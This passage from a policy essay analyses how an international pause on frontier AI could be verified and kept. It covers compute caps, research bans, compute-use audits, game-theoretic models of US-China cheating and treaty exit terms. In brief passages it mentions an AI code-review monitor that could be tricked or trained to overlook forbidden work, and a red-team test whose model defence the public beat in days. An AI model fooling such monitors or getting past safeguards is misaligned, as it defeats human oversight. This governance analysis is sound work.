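The best current estimate of r is about 10, but it is very uncertain. It comes from Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Ho gives an 80% chance that r lies between 2 and 50. If r is 10, a legal run under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could after one year match what once took 10²⁵ FLOP, and after three years what once took 10²⁷.

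For illustration, suppose that a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP with the methods known when the treaty began. The cap would then start with a thousandfold safety margin. The table shows how long that margin would last.

| Annual improvement, r | Equivalent of a legal run after one year | Equivalent after three years | Time until the margin is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 years |
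| 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 years |
| 50 | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.25 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.8 years |

MIRI's draft uses r = 3, from an earlier study that Ho co-wrote. Under his newer estimate, the cap would bind for half as long, even if nobody broke it or voted to change it.

The estimates vary so much because companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and because a test that was hard two years ago may be too easy to measure progress now. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures the yearly fall in the least compute any model used to reach each level of capability. The median fall across levels was 16-fold, and a weighted average, which depends on subjective judgements about which levels matter most, was about 60-fold. Ho warns that fitting lines to a handful of models can give absurd results,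 in one case an improvement of 30,000 times a year.

The rate at which AI prices fall is the wrong value for r in this formula. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of a fixed capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the level. Some of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and changes in what companies charge. Developers also use extra compute in training to make models cheaper to run, which a cap on training would limit. On one test of scientific knowledge, better algorithms account for a price fall of only about 3.2 times a year. Using 900 for r would imply that a thousandfold margin lasts about a year.

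A treaty might also change r. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured progress depends on growing compute. It attributes most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes: the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. Both help more in larger runs. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If developers could no longer increase the size of their runs, they would stop getting this kind of gain.

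This is a good reason to expect slower progress under a cap, but it's hard to say how much slower. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the larger conclusions come from extending the trend lines by five orders of magnitude. Ho also points out that in the year before he wrote, models improved without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data probably explains this.

Some of the better data comes from larger models through distillation, in which a small model learns from a big one's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute. Distillation can bring a small model closer to its teacher, but it doesn't by itself produce a model better than the best existing one. If a treaty stopped the largest models from improving, this source of progress would run out, so the table may overstate how far legal runs could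 go.

However, Ho made his estimate in February 2026, before the sharp acceleration that Amodei dates to that summer. If AI systems are now finding better methods faster than people did, r could be higher than 10.

Governments could respond by lowering the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly review the cap and lower it when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission change its compute thresholds without a full vote in Parliament. Lifland and colleagues want the US government to measure the capabilities of frontier models and adjust its limits on companies' compute use accordingly.

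Governments could use these methods to decide when to lower the cap, but a lower cap is harder to enforce. With r = 10, MIRI's cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP within two years to keep permitting the same capabilities. An unregistered cluster could do a run of that size in a week. The limit on clusters would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to fewer than two after one year. Governments would then have to find equipment that a small business might own, even though they already expect trouble finding clusters of a hundred chips.

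### Checking a ban on research

A compute cap stays effective longer if fewer people are looking for ways to build capable AI with less compute. Peter Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. He classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since people can't be made to forget a method.

But much of this research needs very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Developers produced about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered, and 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of the compute at which a training run would need approval. Scher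 knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

The other half of the innovations needed more compute. Many ideas that work in small experiments also fail in large ones, so researchers trying to advance the frontier eventually need bigger clusters, which are easier to find. The cap and the research ban therefore support each other.

Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking or supporting a research ban. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the most effective for detecting secret projects. Governments could offer rewards and asylum to people who report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, and organisations could have several employees from different divisions sign statements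 that no forbidden work was under way. These measures would be easy to set up, though Scher admits that signed statements would not stop a competent adversary.

For known organisations, such as today's AI companies, he prefers automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and flag any new training method, without showing the rest of the code to a foreign inspector. Other systems could check whether people were using existing models for forbidden research. These checks need more development. An inspector would have to know that the company had submitted all of its code, and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer or trained it to overlook something.

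Inspectors could also review the code for any large training run on registered chips, looking for methods that were unknown when the treaty began. A secret team might still find a better method on a few hidden chips, but it couldn't use it on the biggest machines without risking detection. This looks like one of the most useful ideas on the list, because it relies on the places inspectors can see best.

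Some of the other mechanisms have a discouraging history. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member's territory, but none ever has. Chips that run only approved models would resemble copy protection for films and music, which has a poor record. Scher includes polygraphs as a possible extra layer of screening, although scientists have not established that they are reliable.

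He guesses informally that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to a tenth would reduce r from 10 to about 1.26, and the thousandfold margin would last 30 years instead of three. That is probably too optimistic, because a field that loses most of its researchers also loses a lot of duplicated work. Still, the calculation shows why MIRI's researchers want a research ban despite their misgivings, since making the initial cap ten times stricter would add only one year at r = 10.

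AI systems that can do the research themselves would undermine this estimate. A secret project currently needs both compute and rare experts, any of whom might reveal it. With a capable enough model, it would need only compute. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason. He sees one advantage in automation, since closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

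Those objections are serious, because a government that could read researchers' code, track their jobs and question them about their work could use the same powers against political opponents or research it disliked. Scher acknowledges this danger and is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban. The measures he lists are reasonable ways to discourage large organised projects, but they offer little assurance against a small project that a government is protecting.

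### Accounting for how companies use their compute

A limit inside one country could begin with the companies' own records. In November 2026 Larsen and Dean proposed "verified compute allocation disclosures", in which AI companies would regularly report how they use their computing power and an outside auditor would check the reports.

Each company would log every job run on its chips and measure it in chip-hours. For a research job, the log would list its owner, the chips it used and for how long, its code and data, and any AI agents that started it or that it started. For customer work, the log would list the account, the model and the amount of text. It would also include the conversation, unless the customer's contract required the company to keep no record of it, and note whether the company later used the conversation for training.

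AI systems and people would then sort the jobs by whether they helped make AI more capable. The company would convert the compute from different kinds of chip into a common unit and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In one invented example, 64% of a company's compute goes on improving capabilities, 19% on serving customers, 4% on checking for misuse and 4% on other research, and the rest is mostly idle.

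The company would also publish short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. These would be chosen at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used, so a large project with a misleading label would have a good chance of appearing. The same report would include the auditor's unresolved questions and an estimate of the error. Larsen and Dean would first make the reports part of the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later move the reports into financial disclosures or a law with stronger penalties.

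Once the reports existed, a government could cap the share of compute that goes into capabilities. Larsen and Dean suggest a 15% cap starting in January 2027, which they roughly estimate would cause a year's delay. They would use that year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities work also loses force as companies buy more chips. Lowering the share from 64% to 15% cuts capabilities work by a factor of about 4.3. If a company's total compute grew fourfold a year, its capabilities work would return to its original level after about a year, even with perfect compliance. The company would still do less of this work than it would without the cap, but regulators who wanted a steady slowdown would have to keep reducing the percentage.

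Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure. The system is only a proposal, and how much the error matters depends on what the 6% refers to. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using exactly the 15% allowed by law might be using 21%, which is two-fifths over the limit. That error would be tolerable for public disclosure but large for enforcing such a tight cap.

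The errors they worry about most are work on computers outside the audited system and capabilities research labeled as something else. Neither requires an executive to lie. Staff who know that one label counts against the cap and another doesn't will tend to find reasons to use the second.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to limit this by counting doubtful work as capabilities research and ignoring anything that uses very little compute. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They reject it because they want companies to be able to use the rest of their compute for safety, and because public access to models spreads power and information. But they would drop the exemptions for narrow safety and product work if these proved too hard to judge. That seems right for a rule that has to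 withstand commercial pressure, although it would penalise some useful safety research.

Other forms of pacing need these records too. To enforce a waiting period, an auditor has to know that nobody used the new model for research before the period ended. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could get around almost any restriction of this kind by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. So although a waiting period is easier to define than a cap on capabilities research, it may not be much easier to check.

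*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) finds that capping research compute and delaying the use of new models are about equally good policies, with a slight preference for the cap. The cap slows research immediately, while the delay has more effect in the long run. Ideally governments would use both.

### What inspectors could use now

Several ways of checking compute limits need no technical breakthrough. Governments could already register large data centres, track chip sales, send inspectors to the biggest sites, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report their chips. Companies could start logging their compute at once, though auditors would need time to learn where the logs were unreliable.

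The least developed part of checking compute limits is telling what a chip is doing without seeing its owner's secrets. Scher and colleagues expect on-chip monitoring that could withstand a capable government to take two to five years to develop, and longer to install in enough chips. Less secure versions might be ready in months. Until the more secure versions exist, Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors with continuous physical access, which companies and armies have obvious reasons to resist.

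A cruder method works today, because inspectors can easily confirm that a chip has no power. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would allow the data centres to run again.

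This weakens the argument that a paused company could keep selling its existing products. If switching off the chips is the only trustworthy check, the company would lose those products too, and the pressure to end the pause would be far greater. Continuous inspection might avoid a complete shutdown, but only if both governments trusted it. Better verification would therefore make a treaty easier to keep as well as harder to cheat on, and people who oppose a pause today could still reasonably support funding research on it.

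The advantage of policing chips could also disappear if developers create a dangerous model before a limit takes effect. Peter Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. The weights of one of the best freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no country could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. He counts models that could greatly speed up AI research as dangerous. If Amodei is right about how much AI already contributes to building its successors, some companies may be close to building such a model.

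Rules about the number and location of chips are much easier to enforce than rules about product choices. Rules about what the chips are used for are harder to enforce, because an inspector has to judge whether a job counts as training, safety research or serving customers. Checking whether a company has kept its model off the internet poses much the same problem. A limit on large clusters mostly avoids the need to judge what each job is for, but it becomes less sufficient on its own each year as algorithms improve.

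## Whether the United States and China could keep an agreement

A treaty needs inspectors only if one of the governments might want to cheat. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding a training run from on-site inspectors to taking off in a plane without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison seems fair for large data centres but too optimistic for small clusters. A government would risk getting caught only if it expected to gain from cheating, and critics and advocates of a pause disagree about whether it would gain.

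### What each country gains by racing

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives an example in which two rival powers each choose whether to pause or race. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of advanced AI is worth another 4. They share control equally if both pause or both race, but a country that races alone gets all of it. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. If both pause, each gets:

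0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

Gan's two countries are generic. The table puts the United States and China in their places, with the American payoff first in each cell.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| United States races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both countries race and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly how Belrose and Matthew Barnett see a pause.

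The game changes if both governments think one country racing alone is about as dangerous as two. Suppose they put the chance of catastrophe at 40% in either case:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| United States races | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each country now prefers to pause if the other pauses. With Gan's other numbers, this happens once the chance of catastrophe from a single racer passes 34%. Scher argued that a cheater would gain nothing because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builder too. In this example, a government could be much less sure of that than MIRI's researchers are and still prefer to pause if the other country did.

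The choice also depends on how much a government values control. With Gan's original risks, a government that valued it at less than 2, instead of 4, would do better to pause whatever its rival did. Many people in both countries seem to value it far more highly. An essay in Lawfare that criticises the race describes a belief among participants that the winner will "rule the world", and warns that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out.

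Even when neither country wants to cheat, an agreement can fail because they distrust each other. In the second table, a government that expects its rival to race should race too. It should pause only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the rival will pause. Amir's argument that governments distrust each other too much to slow down therefore still has force, even if both are very afraid of AI.

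### What detection and penalties add

With the payoffs in the first table, inspection has to make cheating unprofitable. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody notices in time. If its rival does notice, the rival goes back to racing and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, q, is high enough:

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

A detection chance of about 32% would be enough to make cheating a bad bet. Inspectors could therefore deter cheating without catching nearly every violation, which makes the gaps in MIRI's scheme look less serious. But a government that cheated anyway would still have about a 68% chance of succeeding, and people who think one success could kill everyone will want a much higher chance of detection.

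Extra penalties lower the chance of detection a treaty needs to deter cheating. If sanctions reduced the cheater's payoff by another 1.0, a 22% chance would be enough. But nobody could easily impose such sanctions on the United States or China, so Gan assumes that the only punishment is the rival's return to racing.

That threat works only if the rival would carry it out. In the first table it would, because racing second is worth 1.0 and staying paused alone is worth 0.6. A government that feared AI enough might prefer to stay paused, since a second racer would make catastrophe more likely. Fear of AI makes a country less likely to cheat, but it can also make it less able to deter a rival that isn't afraid.

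With the payoffs in the second table, by contrast, neither government wants to cheat if the other is complying, so inspectors mainly have to reassure each government that the other has stopped.

### How long a cheater would need

Each country has to detect a violation by the other early enough to respond. Gan's main contribution is to estimate how much time it would have, and how that time would change as a pause goes on.

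The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. It begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes 18 months to get from one to the other at full speed. The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

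If the leader stops, the follower soon has less to learn from it. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, and the last part of the catch-up depends on the follower's own, slower research. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the time to catch up is:

ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If u is 4, the follower takes about twice as long as the original lead to catch up, so a leader six months ahead could pause for about a year before the follower passed it. Lifland and colleagues made the same point about the American lead, and Gan takes the 12-month target from their group's work.

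Now suppose that both countries agree to pause capability research and the follower secretly resumes. The leader has until the follower catches up to find out and restart. Evidence of cheating arrives at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. With w months to respond, the chance of at least one finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). To deter cheating with the payoffs in the first table, monitoring has to satisfy:

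m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

The number 0.383 measures the temptation to cheat. It is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0).

However, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, while pausing together instead of racing raises it by 1.5. Neither country will accept monitoring that takes away more than it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most about 0.056. An agreement is possible only if monitoring within that limit is enough for deterrence. With these numbers, the leader needs at least 6.89 months to respond.

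At the start of the pause, the leading country has a 12-month lead. But compute keeps growing, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up sooner, even though neither country's models have improved.

| Months into the pause | Time for a cheating follower to catch up | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
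| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0. After 18.9 months, the agreement is worth less than that once the countries pay for enough monitoring, so by month 24 both would rather race. A fixed standard for inspectors would fail too. At the start of the pause, inspectors could take ten months to discover a secret project and still leave the leader time to restart. A year into the pause, the same delay would be more than a month too long.

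### Compute overhang

Critics usually worry about compute overhang at the end of a pause, when developers could suddenly train on all the chips made in the meantime. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, so a developer would have 16 times as much after two years. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research would be only about four times as fast.

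Companies could use the extra chips to serve customers during the pause and switch them to training when it ended. A pause that let companies keep selling their products would therefore give them a good commercial reason to build up an overhang.

Gan's argument adds a danger during the pause itself, because the same growing stock of chips makes cheating faster. One remedy would be to stop compute from growing. The time a cheating follower needed would then stay the same throughout the pause, so the agreement would not weaken over time. Gan's result therefore makes the power to limit chip production in MIRI's draft treaty look much more important. Better algorithms discovered during the pause would have much the same effect as more chips, so a production limit would not be enough by itself.

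The size of an overhang is hard to estimate. Gan treats the growth of compute as fixed but acknowledges that slowing AI down could change how much companies invest. A long pause might discourage them from buying chips, while a pause with a known and fairly early end date might encourage them to buy more.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence, and took the length of the full-speed race and the size of the lead from judgements by the AI Futures Project. The cost of monitoring is also illustrative. Changing a single input can move the date a long way.

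| Change to the example | Last month at which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |
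| The leader expects 60% of control in a race, not half | 2.9 |

The proposed pause lasts 36 months. With cheaper monitoring, the limit is 31.8 months because the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up.

The general pattern is more convincing than any of the dates. In every variation where an agreement leaves some time to respond, growing compute shortens that time. Better verification would help by catching more cheating and by making the agreement easy enough to keep.

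Two other assumptions affect how worried the leader should be. Gan assumes that the leader would always need 12 months of cheating to win. If that period also shrank as compute grew, the leader's cheating could make the agreement fail at 12.4 months. A Chinese government would also have at least as much reason to fear a secret American project as Americans have to fear a Chinese one, though American readers tend to assume that China would be the cheater.

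The example also treats being overtaken as a serious loss. Suppose the follower cheated from the first day and the leader did nothing for the full 36 months. The follower would pass the leader's frozen models, but the leader would still reach the end of the race first, in month 39.6, because its own research is much faster. Cheating by China would then matter mainly if China could use a temporary lead for something decisive, such as a cyberattack. However, the baseline follower's own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with only 1.7% of its compute, an estimate that is probably too low for China.

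The catastrophe risks in the payoff tables are also much lower than those in Gan's simulation, where a full-speed race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather stay paused than restart, so its threat to restart couldn't deter the other country. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be survivable enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement would then last only until month 10.4. If the risk were much lower, each country would gain less from cooperating, and at the baseline cost of monitoring the agreement would fail almost immediately.

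Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matched the best human experts, and restart in 2040. This five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's baseline allows, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute, or both. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a similar call for a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

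### How agreements end

A government can also leave an agreement openly or let it expire. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how earlier treaties on weapons and the environment provide for this. None of them lists conditions that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Their exit provisions mostly cover a country that wants to leave before then.

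Their histories show several ways for a treaty to lose its force:

- The Washington Naval Treaty allowed any party to end it with two years' notice after a minimum term of about 14 years. Several parties had already violated its spirit or its terms before Japan gave notice.
- New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, got a five-year extension a month before it was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now run out.
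- North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still don't recognise it.
- Nobody has formally left the Biological Weapons Convention, but Boris Yeltsin admitted that Russia had violated it.
- Countries in the Paris climate agreement had until February 2025 to submit new emissions plans. By September, only 57 of 194 had done so.

The last two cases are a problem for people who want to make withdrawal difficult, because a country that can't leave may stay and cheat, or stop doing what it promised. Finke makes a similar point about sovereignty, arguing that a government is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little freedom to change its mind.

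Finke compares several conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute. In order of importance, a condition should be accurate (meeting it should mean that AI has become safe enough), respect sovereignty, be easy to verify and have a good precedent. No option does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to verify but has nothing to do with safety, and developers who expect the limit to expire can spend the remaining time preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be fairly easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose.

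Progress on safety would be the most accurate condition for resuming training, if experts could agree on how to measure it. One possible measure is a test in which well-paid attackers try to make a model produce harmful output. In one test that Finke cites, no tester got past a new defence on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of work. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did it within five days. A government that had promised to resume training after the first test would have resumed too early.

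Finke therefore suggests postponing the choice. Governments would limit training compute for five years and set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. A government could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to compete.

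Finke's version is more flexible than MIRI's draft, which has no end date and requires a country that leaves to give a year's notice and lose its large chip clusters. Governments would probably find Finke's version easier to sign. Open withdrawal is also less dangerous than secret cheating, because the other members know about it at once and can prepare to restart.

But the five-year deadline looks like a weakness. Extending the agreement would require consent, so a government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Developers who expected this would stockpile chips, and the overhang would be largest just as the limit disappeared. It would be safer to extend the agreement by default and let a government that objected withdraw. Raising the limit in steps, as Finke envisages, would also reduce the jump.

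### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The two governments have so far agreed to nothing that would limit training. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He urged AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

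Both governments published the results of that visit. The Chinese list includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting in November; a communication channel for AI incidents; and a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a White House fact sheet with the same dialogue and channel. It adds that both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though the Chinese list calls it AI.

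The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had also agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

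| Commitment | Form |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Written statements by both governments, September |
| Communication channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments, September |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump's oral account, November |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's oral account, November |

Bessent's wording shows why the difference matters. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first rule would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

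The written commitments are vague too. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to talk regularly before an emergency. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the September visit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts still valued regular contact between officials.

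The channel resembles part of the second stage of MIRI's gradual start, but the two governments haven't agreed to give notice of large training runs, which that stage also includes. The November understanding fits Amir's prediction that armies would accept human control over lethal force because each wants it anyway. Neither step requires a government to give up something it values, so they are weak evidence about a pause, but they show that the two governments can discuss AI risk while competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, and the leaders still met.

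### Would China agree while it is behind?

In July 2026, Finke estimated that American models were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei's estimate in November was 6 to 12 months. Such comparisons are uncertain because the leading labs have models they haven't released.

The American lead in computing power looks larger. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that export controls leave Chinese researchers with access to far less computing power, though it also calls the researchers "incredibly inventive". Bessent, who was defending the administration's chip policy, said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, but he gave no measurement.

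The lead in chips may matter more for an agreement than the lead in models. In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement to work. If neither country learned from the other, the leader would need to be 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal compute before an agreement could begin, or 4.9 months ahead of a follower with a quarter as much.

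That is one argument for negotiating while China is behind. China also has reasons to want an agreement now. If AI systems have begun to speed up their own development, a seven-month gap could soon mean a much larger difference in power, and a pause would stop the gap from growing. A Chinese government that expected to lose the race would be giving up a small chance of winning for protection against losing.

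China might also care less about winning than many Americans assume. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the idea of a race may rest on basic misconceptions about China's AI priorities. If so, the Chinese government values control less than Gan's example assumes, and would find it easier to stop. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China already requires developers to register and test models, and has written the world's most detailed AI rules without dramatically slowing innovation. Those rules show that Beijing can control its companies, but they don't show that it would restrain a secret project of its own.

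The case against relying on China starts from the same gap in chips, which a pause might give China time to close even if both countries kept every promise about training. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own supply, which suggests it is willing to accept weaker hardware now for independence later. Growing Chinese production would shorten the time America had to respond to cheating and could eventually make the agreement unenforceable.

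A pause could also lock in China's disadvantage. In Gan's calculations, if the leader expects 60% of control in a race and a joint pause preserves that split, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, and the agreement fails after 2.9 months. So being behind makes China more willing to agree only if it expects a pause to leave it in a better position than a race would. But better terms for China would reduce what the United States gains by signing.

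The United States could avoid this bargain by slowing down alone. In *America First*, mtslive asks whether that is possible, on the view that no other country can produce a frontier model. Gan's simulation offers some support for a short pause. If the leader alone paused for 12 months and used the time for safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe would fall from 80% to 29%. A joint pause of the same length would reduce it only slightly further, to 27%. An agreement becomes much more valuable after the first year, because the leader can't safely continue the pause alone, and a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%.

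Those low figures assume that the first country to finish can protect the world from the other's AI. If it can't, even a joint two-year pause leaves a 79% risk, mostly because the follower eventually builds dangerous systems with less safety research. In that case the United States would need China to adopt better safety practices as well as pause.

China would plausibly agree to a pause while it is behind, but an agreement that did nothing about chip production would give China more reason each year to break it. Xi's calls for safeguards don't settle whether China would be cautious itself, because a country that is behind benefits from its rival's caution either way. A Chinese offer to admit inspectors or limit its own chip production would be much better evidence. The United States could test China's willingness by offering to accept the same limits, which would also show China whether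 the American government was serious.
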